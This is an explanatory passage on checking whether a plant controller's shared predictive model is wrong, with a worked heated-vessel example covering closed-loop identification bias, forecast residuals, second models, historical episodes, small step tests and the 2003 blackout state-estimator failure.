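Some planners exploit errors in their models. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trained a planner for a simulated robot arm inside a learned model. The model predicted that a gripper that missed a cube would still pick it up, an error that better search could not have fixed. The researchers then ran the planner in the actual test environment, added its failures to the model's training data and retrained both the planner and the model. The success rate on the harder tasks rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with one type of model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another.

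Other tests found less of a problem. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared the returns that several planners predicted for their own plans with the returns they received. Every planner overestimated its return, by 2.05 to 2.19 points when planning 10 steps ahead and by 2.41 to 2.56 at 30 steps. But the overestimates were similar across planners, and the study found no evidence that its stronger optimiser exploited the model more than random sampling did. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), the gap between predicted and actual returns was small on the one task examined, probably because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step.

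The controller's move may well be good. The researchers in all three cases could tell how far to trust the predictions because they compared them with results from outside the model.

### Four objections

One objection is that operators see whole trajectories as well as scores, and may notice an impossible one. Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, show that people can do this. Their system played a strategy game by using a learned model to predict the results of up to 20 actions, two moves ahead. Five of its developers and designers studied the predictions for about four hours. In one prediction, a damaged base regained health, which the rules don't allow. In another, the opponent had units that it had no buildings to produce. The team then wrote a script to search for the health error, and found it shortly before the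 end of four of the six lost games it checked.

Oregon State University reports that, in related studies, reviewers who aren't AI experts could also spot such violations of common sense, though their success varied widely when they explored without a set procedure. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) reports that a structured review made participants more effective.

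This is a good reason to display trajectories. But the developers had chosen games the system had lost, so they knew there was probably something to find, and Lam and colleagues warn that finding it in an unguided search could be very hard. More importantly, a wrong prediction usually looks possible. The vessel's predicted temperature rises smoothly to 89 °C, and the curve would have the same shape if the gain were 3 °C. An operator might catch the error by remembering that the last 1% of steam added 3 °C, but then the evidence against the model comes from the operator's memory of the plant. The query supplies only the prediction to compare it with.

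The controller's objective may leave out things the operator cares about, such as valve wear or a margin for surprises, so the operator can sensibly choose the move that scores worse. Weighing €50 an hour against 5 °C of extra margin is one of the best uses of a shared model, but the operator still relies on the model for both numbers. If the true gain is 3 °C, the two moves end 7.5 °C apart, and the controller's move has no margin.

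The third objection is that many controllers aren't exact optimisers, so step 3 of the argument fails. A learned policy might open the valve by 4% when 4.5% would score higher in its own simulator. The operator could find this out with a single query, which would show a gain of €10 an hour.

An optimiser that plans only a short way ahead can also do worse over a longer run. Bakshi and Bose gave the planner for a simulated one-legged robot the true objective and the true physics, but it planned only 20 steps ahead in a run of 200. When it followed the scores more closely, its result fell from 575 to 396, and in most of those runs the robot fell over before the end. A tool that simulated all 200 steps could have shown that a gentler plan did better.

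If an alternative scores better than the controller's move in the tool, either the controller is falling short of its own objective in its own model, or the tool and the controller have made different assumptions. The result doesn't show that the alternative would do better in the plant. An operator who tries ten alternatives and keeps the best is also optimising, so the winning alternative will probably look better than it is.

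The last objection is that a query can expose a wrong limit or setting. Suppose someone limited the vessel to 85 °C last week and forgot about it. The controller plans +2%, and when the operator asks about +4.5%, the tool reports that the move would break the limit by 4 °C. The operator knows that the limit should be 90 °C and corrects it. This works because people can read a limit and compare it with what they know. A gain is harder to check because the operator may never see it, and may not know what it should be even if the tool displays it.

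### Which questions a shared model can answer

| Question | What a query on the shared model provides | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the controller predict each move will lead? | The predicted paths, 89 °C and 84 °C | Nothing, for an MPC |
| Why does the controller prefer its move? | The €50 an hour and any limits involved | Nothing, for an MPC |
| Are its limits and prices the intended ones? | The settings that affect the answer | The operator's knowledge of what they should be |
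| Will the vessel really settle at 89 °C? | Only the prediction in question | Evidence about the model and the instruments |
| Is +4.5% really better than +2%? | A win that was guaranteed in advance | Evidence that the errors are too small to reverse the ranking |

The first two rows are less simple for a learned policy. Running the policy in its simulator shows where its moves would lead in the simulator, but the policy may have learned its preferences from experience that doesn't match the simulator. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) trained a blackjack player on a small, fixed set of past games. The player's learned values overstated the risk of going over 21 after taking another card, so it stopped too early. Simulating the game forward gave different outcomes from those the player had learned to expect.

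They also show that, in general, nobody can work out after training which future a learned value stands for. In their example, two different routes both end in a reward of 2, so the starting point has a value of 2 whichever route the policy would take. They therefore record the expected future states alongside the values while the policy is learning. An engineer who wants that record for a plant's policy must arrange it before training starts.

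## Finding out whether the model is wrong

When the tool and the controller share a model, evidence of the model's errors has to come from the plant, its records, or a separately built model. Most plants have years of records, but a model can match all of them and still be wrong about a move nobody has tried.

### Good records, wrong model

Suppose the vessel really responds as

temperature deviation = 3u + d,

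where u is the change in the steam valve in percent and d is the number of degrees the feed would add if nobody touched the valve. To keep the sums short, this example uses settled temperatures and ignores the time they take to arrive.

For years, the valve has followed the rule u = −0.25d. When the feed warmed the vessel by 4 °C, the valve closed by 1%, which removed 3 °C and left the vessel 1 °C above normal. When the feed cooled the vessel by 4 °C, the valve opened by 1% and the vessel ended up 1 °C below normal. So in the records, more steam always goes with a lower temperature. The rule means that d = −4u, so the deviation is 3u − 4u, or −u.

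A model fitted to these records will predict that each extra 1% of steam cools the vessel by 1 °C. It will also predict next month's temperatures perfectly, as long as the same rule moves the valve. But if an operator asks what happens when the valve opens by 2% and the feed stays the same, the model will predict a fall of 2 °C, when the real vessel would warm by 6 °C.

*Data Quality Over Quantity* (Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2022) retells a classic example from distillation. Reflux is the liquid returned to the top of a column, and more of it makes the top product purer. Yet the records show more reflux when purity is lower, because operators and the controller both add reflux when purity drops.

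Whether the sign flips depends on the rule for moving the valve. If the vessel's steam valve had closed by 0.5% for each degree of warming from the feed, the records would show a gain of +1 °C per percent, the right sign but a third of the true size. If the rule had cancelled the feed's effect exactly, the temperature would never have moved, and steam would seem to have no effect.

Everyone in the control room knows that steam heats, so they would soon notice a gain with the wrong sign, but a gain of the wrong size is harder to spot. Suppose the feed's effect has a standard deviation of 4 °C, and people also move the valve for unrelated reasons, such as a production plan. If those unrelated moves have a standard deviation of s percent, the fitted gain is 3 − 4 ÷ (1 + s²).

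| Unrelated valve moves (standard deviation) | Fitted gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 °C per percent | 3 °C per percent |
| 1% | 1.0 °C per percent | 3 °C per percent |
| 1.7% | 2.0 °C per percent | 3 °C per percent |
| 3% | 2.6 °C per percent | 3 °C per percent |

The third row gives the same wrong gain that, in the previous section, made the controller's move look better than the operator's. An ordinary fit to ordinary records is enough to produce that gain.

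Recording the feed temperature doesn't help if the valve always moves in step with it, because the fit can't separate their effects. But an engineer who knew from the old rule that each 1% of steam had accompanied 4 °C of cooling from the feed could add 4 to the fitted −1 and recover the true 3. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) makes the same point about heat exchangers: what engineers can learn from such data depends partly on what they know about the controller.

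Control engineers have studied this problem for decades under the name closed-loop identification. *Closed-loop identification revisited* (1999) brought the main methods into one framework. In *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification* (1999), Ljung and Forssell traced the bias to the correlation between the valve's movements and the disturbances. They showed that an engineer can avoid it with a suitable noise model, which describes how disturbances rise and fade. Lecture slides from Linköping University give a formula for the size of the bias, which is small if the noise model is accurate, if feedback causes little of the valve's movement, or if the valve moves a lot compared with the disturbances.

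Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, in *Identification of processes in closed loop*, showed that direct fitting gives correct estimates in a number of cases despite feedback. Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne (1996), in *For Model-based Control Design, Closed-loop Identification Gives Better Performance*, found that closed-loop experiments are best for designing a controller, provided the chosen type of model can represent the plant exactly. But a what-if tool has to predict the effects of moves the controller wouldn't make, which is harder than supporting the controller in its usual work.

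One remedy is to fit the plant's response to setpoint changes instead of to the valve. If people change setpoints for reasons unrelated to the feed, the feed can't distort the result in the same way. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) uses this indirect approach. For linear plants, the estimate approaches the truth as data accumulate, under the usual statistical conditions. For nonlinear plants, a smaller bias remains. The records still have to contain enough setpoint changes.

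Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, call a twin correct if it gives the right range of outcomes for every sequence of actions, including those nobody took. They say that even infinitely many records can't establish this without further assumptions, because something unrecorded may have influenced both the action and the result. But the records are safe to use if somebody chose the actions at random, or if the recorded conditions and the action fully determine what happens next. Operators can't assume the second condition holds in a refinery that measures only some of its flows and purities.

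Models built from heat and mass balances are less exposed to this problem, but engineers usually tune some of their parameters to plant records.

### Comparing forecasts with the thermometer

The easiest check is to save each forecast and compare it with what happened. Suppose the controller opens the valve by 4.5%, the valve stays there, and the true gain is 3. After 10 minutes the model predicts 85.7 °C and the thermometer shows 88.5 °C. The difference, called the residual, passes half a degree after 1.2 minutes. The vessel takes 13.5 minutes to reach 90 °C, so the operator has about 12 minutes to close the valve a little.

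A tool that answers questions about the next hour should test forecasts of about that length. A controller that corrects itself every minute needs to predict only one minute ahead, and a wrong gain has little effect in that time. After a routine adjustment of 0.2%, the error would be 0.02 °C, too small for any plant thermometer to detect. The tool also has to rerun each old forecast with the moves the controller went on to make. Otherwise, it will count the effects of those later corrections as model error.

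The extra 2.8 °C after 10 minutes could come from a warmer feed rather than an error in the model. One way to tell is to record each residual with the move that preceded it. If the model's gain is too low, the vessel will be hotter than predicted after the valve opens and colder than predicted after it closes, whereas a warmer feed makes it hotter than predicted in both cases.

Mertens and Denil (2025), in *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins*, apply this kind of comparison to a gantry crane of the type used in ports. They take measures that engineers normally use before a model goes into service and keep calculating them afterwards, because maintenance, wear and user error change the real machine. One is the root mean square error, which gives the typical size of the residuals in their original units. Another divides each residual by the expected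 spread of the prediction, so that half a degree counts for more on a steady vessel than on an erratic one. When the measures show a change, they re-estimate the model's parameters from past data. They also describe earlier work on a small laboratory factory that set one threshold for a warning and a higher one for a failure. That would suit a control room, because small drifts need not set off a full alarm.

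Mertens and Denil point out that the comparison covers only the conditions in which the real system operates. This is a serious limitation. Going by the vessel's records, the model with a gain of −1 would pass this check every day until someone moved the valve for a new reason.

Backtesting means running a model on past data and comparing its predictions with the results. *Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation (TEVV) of Digital Twins* (2025) recommends it along with tests on unseen data, field tests and pilot studies. But backtesting on a held-back year of records also won't reveal that the model has the wrong sign for the valve's effect if the same rule moved the valve that year. A field test can, because somebody can choose the moves. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) argues that decision-making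 is the defining function of a digital twin. If so, the model also has to rank moves correctly, and a close fit to the temperature record doesn't show that it does.

### A checker for a nuclear reactor

In *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System*, Lin, Athe and colleagues (2020) built a residual check into a system that advises reactor operators. They tested it on a simulation of the sodium-cooled Experimental Breeder Reactor II. In the test accident, one of the two main pumps slows to half speed, and the system has to determine whether and how to speed up the other.

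The most important temperature is the peak at the centre of the fuel, which the researchers assume no sensor can measure. One neural network estimates it from three sodium temperatures. A second network predicts how high it will go under each available action, and the system recommends the action with the largest safety margin. After the operator acts, a discrepancy checker compares the estimated temperature with the predicted one. If they differ by more than a set limit, the checker recommends an emergency shutdown.

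In the main test, the simulated reactor peaked at 698.8 °C without any action, above the 685 °C limit. The system recommended running the second pump at 150% of its normal speed and predicted that this would lower the peak to 664.1 °C. The simulated peak with this change was 655.5 °C. The prediction was about 9 °C too high, but the error didn't affect the decision.

When the pump slowed faster than in any training example, the system did worse and rated a substantial share of unsafe outcomes as safe. Lin and colleagues had left the discrepancy checker out of those runs. They state that it would detect such cases and recommend a shutdown, but they don't report how often or how quickly it does so, which is what an operator would most want to know.

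The checker also depends on an estimate. If the network that estimates the fuel temperature errs in the same direction as the one that predicts it, the two may agree while the fuel overheats. This is a real risk because both networks learned from the same simulation code. The researchers also used that code in place of a reactor, to isolate the networks' errors, so the test did not include any differences between the code and a real reactor.

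A checker like this works after the operator has made the move. That is acceptable if the operator can still undo the move or bring the plant to a safe state, such as reactor shutdown. At the vessel, closing the valve is usually enough. But if the move has already spoiled a batch or damaged a catalyst, the operator can only use the residual to explain the loss.

Running such a check takes little more than data storage and someone's time to investigate. Correcting the model afterwards can take much more effort. *Trustworthiness in Digital Twin Systems* (2026) notes that certification rules in energy and aerospace govern how organisations validate, update and approve the models. An engineer who finds a wrong gain may therefore not be allowed to change it right away.

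### Asking a second model

The operator could test the same move on another model. Suppose the controller's model came from plant records, and an engineer builds a second one from the heat content of steam and the size of the vessel. If the second model gives a different gain, say 3 °C per percent, at least one of the two is wrong, and the operator has a good reason to hold back before the move affects the plant.

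Agreement between two models is harder to interpret. If each has a 10% chance of a serious error, both are wrong 1% of the time when the errors are independent, but 5% of the time when half of the first model's errors also appear in the second. The value of checking against a second model depends almost entirely on this overlap, which is hard to measure.

Software engineers once hoped that programs written by separate people to do the same job would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program from the same specification for deciding from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment.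 The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they already had good reason to trust.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been only about 127 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

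About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Programs from different universities failed together, as did programs from the same university, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as others. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people who work separately still make mistakes in the same places.

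They conclude that the gain from extra versions may be smaller than the theory predicts, not that extra versions are useless. They also warn that the result may not extend to other programs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence at extremely high levels of reliability.

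Plant models probably share more errors than the students' programs did. Two engineering teams may leave out the same sticking valve, use readings from the same faulty thermometer, or fit their models to the same closed-loop records and both get a gain of 2. The heat-balance model avoids the last problem only if nobody has tuned it to those records.

Language models have made extra versions much cheaper to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions of a program written from one specification, and they could do the same with plant models. But if one language model writes twenty plant models from one description, they may share most of their mistakes.

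Maintaining a model takes more work than building it. Siang and colleagues cite a Japanese survey in which the most pressing problem with models that estimate product quality was keeping them up to date, ahead of their accuracy. A second plant model doubles that work. If the engineers neglect it, its predictions will soon differ from the first model's for uninteresting reasons, and operators will learn to ignore the differences.

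It also helps to decide beforehand what to do if the models disagree. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, where two programs controlled the wing slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a threshold for long enough, the system disconnected and backup procedures took over. On Swedish railways, signals turned red when two programs disagreed. For the vessel, a sensible default might be to make only the part of the move that is safe according to both models. With gains of 2 and 3, that is +3%, which takes the vessel to a predicted 86 °C and 89 °C respectively.

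### Looking for times when someone made the move

Operators at the Swedish pulp mills already search their records for similar days, and they can test a forecast the same way. If the tool predicts that +2% will take the vessel to 84 °C, and on three comparable days it went to 86 °C, something is missing from the model. This check can catch effects nobody thought to model, since the real plant includes all of them.

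As with the fitted model, the reason for opening the valve may also have changed the temperature. Siang and colleagues explain how to tell from the plant's database whether a control loop was on automatic or manual at the time. Knowing this helps, but an operator controlling the valve manually also reacts to a cold feed. The most useful episodes are those in which the valve moved for reasons unrelated to the vessel's condition, such as a production plan or a valve failure.

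Cornish and colleagues have a method that works even when nobody knows the reasons. It can only prove a model wrong, never right. Suppose that on all the occasions when the vessel was in its present condition, the tool's average forecast for +2% is 84 °C. On 80% of those occasions someone did open the valve by 2%, and the vessel then averaged 86 °C. On the other 20% they did something else, so the effect of +2% is unknown. But the temperature would have been somewhere, say between 80 °C and 95 °C. The true average for +2% therefore lies between

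0.8 × 86 + 0.2 × 80 = 84.8 °C and 0.8 × 86 + 0.2 × 95 = 87.8 °C.

The forecast of 84 °C falls outside this range, so the tool is wrong about the +2% move, whatever the operators' reasons were. With real data, an engineer would also have to allow for the limited number of occasions.

If people had chosen +2% only half the time, the range would run from 83 °C to 90.5 °C, which would not rule out the forecast. The rarer the move, the wider the range. This makes the method less useful for what-if queries, because operators often ask about moves that the controller seldom or never makes.

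Cornish and colleagues tried the method on a simulator of human physiology, using the hospital records of 11,677 patients with sepsis. They used 5% of the records to choose what to test and the rest to run the tests. The simulator failed on 10 of the 14 quantities examined. For instance, its skin temperatures were consistently too low and its sodium levels too high. Comparing simulated and recorded values directly could be misleading. In one case the values looked close, but the method showed that the simulator was wrong. In another they looked further apart, but the difference could have come from the doctors' reasons for choosing the treatment.

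The method assumes that the process hasn't changed since the records began. Siang and colleagues list several ways a plant can change, including differences in feed quality, new equipment and fouling (the build-up of deposits). The vessel may have been cleaner during an episode last year than it is today. Searching old records takes little effort and doesn't disturb the process, but it reveals little about how a vessel will behave at 89 °C if it has never run at that temperature.

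### A small test move

The most direct check is to make a small move and compare the result with the model's prediction. Suppose the vessel is steady at 80 °C and the operator opens the valve by 2% for five minutes, then returns it. If the model is right, the temperature should rise by 2 × 2 × (1 − e^(−0.5)), or 1.57 °C. If the true gain is 3 rather than 2, it should rise by 2.36 °C. Either way, the vessel stays far below its limit and almost returns to 80 °C within half an hour after the test. The operator has to switch the valve to manual control during the test.

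A reading of 2.36 °C doesn't prove that the gain is 3. The gain could still be 2 if the vessel responds faster than the model assumes. Or a feed carrying 2 °C of extra heat could have arrived just as the valve opened, which would account for the 0.79 °C discrepancy. Holding the valve open longer distinguishes between some of these explanations, and a second test in the opposite direction half an hour later distinguishes between others.

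| What is true of the vessel | +2% for 5 minutes | +2% held for 30 minutes | Later test of −2% for 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is right | +1.6 °C | +3.8 °C | −1.6 °C |
| The gain is 3 | +2.4 °C | +5.7 °C | −2.4 °C |
| The gain is 2, but the time constant is 5.6 minutes | +2.4 °C | +4.0 °C | −2.4 °C |
| The gain is 2, but a warmer feed arrives with the first move | +2.4 °C | +5.7 °C | −1.6 °C |

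Only a true gain of 3 produces all three results in its row. An operator who needs to know the final temperature therefore needs a longer test, or at least two. Tossing a coin to decide which direction to test first also guards against the subtler error of opening the valve for the test just when the vessel seems to need heat.

Testing the model can cost little. If the vessel is already at 89 °C, the operator has to test by closing the valve, since even the model predicts that opening it by 2% would take the vessel to 90.6 °C. Closing it by 2% for five minutes costs about €5 in lost heat if the gain is 3, compared with the €375 an hour that separated the two moves in the earlier example.

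At many process plants, engineers collect data for controllers through step tests, which are deliberate changes to a valve or setpoint. Siang and colleagues recommend these tests when the existing records show too little variation, with a detailed plan agreed with the plant's staff. Mertens and Denil assume that nobody can experiment on a running system, except perhaps during scheduled downtime, which is too strict for these plants.

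However, a test is unsafe when the plant is close to a limit that protects people or equipment, when the move could trigger an automatic shutdown, or when the effect won't reverse, as with a reaction that speeds up as it heats. During an upset, a test adds another disturbance, and nobody can interpret the result. In a large unit, it may also disturb a neighbouring column whose operator doesn't know about the test.

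Other tests are safe but too slow. An operator who has to decide in ten minutes can't wait for a test on a column that takes six hours to settle. If steam takes three minutes to affect the vessel, a five-minute test shows only the first two minutes of the response, and the temperature difference between gains of 2 and 3 shrinks to about 0.4 °C by the time the valve closes. In such plants the tests have to happen on quiet days, well before anyone needs the result.

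A small test is also informative only about conditions close to those in which it was run. A test at 80 °C can show that the gain is 3 there, but the vessel could behave differently at 89 °C. An operator who wants to reach 89 °C can move in steps of 1%, let the vessel settle after each step, and compare the rise with the forecast before taking the next.

### The afternoon of 14 August 2003

A check that finds a fault may also leave operators without a tool until someone repairs the model. This happened on the North American power grid in 2003, on the day of a blackout that affected an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Ontario. The blackout interrupted 61,800 megawatts of demand and left some areas of the United States without power for two days, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003).

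The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) coordinated reliability for part of the affected region. Its software included a state estimator, which fitted a model of the network to measured flows and voltages. Contingency analysis then started from that estimate and ran a series of automatic what-if queries, each simulating the loss of one line or generator.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes how both stages failed. At about 12:15 the estimator's results stopped matching the measurements. A line had gone out of service, but nobody had linked its status to the estimator, so the model still included it. An analyst corrected this and had a good solution by 13:00. While looking for the fault, the analyst had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and forgot to switch it back on.

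MISO noticed at about 14:40. The estimator then failed again because another line, which belonged to a neighbouring area, had tripped at 14:02 and the model still showed it in service. An engineer suspected this line, but an operator mistakenly said it was running, and it took about twenty minutes before a telephone call to the neighbouring coordinator confirmed that it was out. The software was working normally again by 16:04, about two minutes before the failures began to cascade.

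Without a valid estimate, MISO could not run its contingency analysis, so it could not warn that losing one more major line in northern Ohio would overload others. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force also blamed poor understanding of the system, poor awareness of its condition and inadequate tree trimming. An up-to-date model might have produced a warning, but nobody can say whether people would have acted on it in time.

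The mismatch with the measurements showed that the model was out of date, but people needed most of the afternoon to find out why. Plant models depend on similar facts that instruments may not report, such as a hand valve that someone has closed or a pump that is out for repair.

A plant's estimator may fail less visibly. Moving horizon estimation can account for a mismatch by including an unmeasured disturbance, so it may attribute the effect of a closed valve to a disturbance and return a plausible but wrong state. The tool can make this easier to catch by displaying the estimated disturbance. If the estimate for the vessel relies on a feed 8 °C colder than usual, the operator can call the upstream unit to check the feed temperature.
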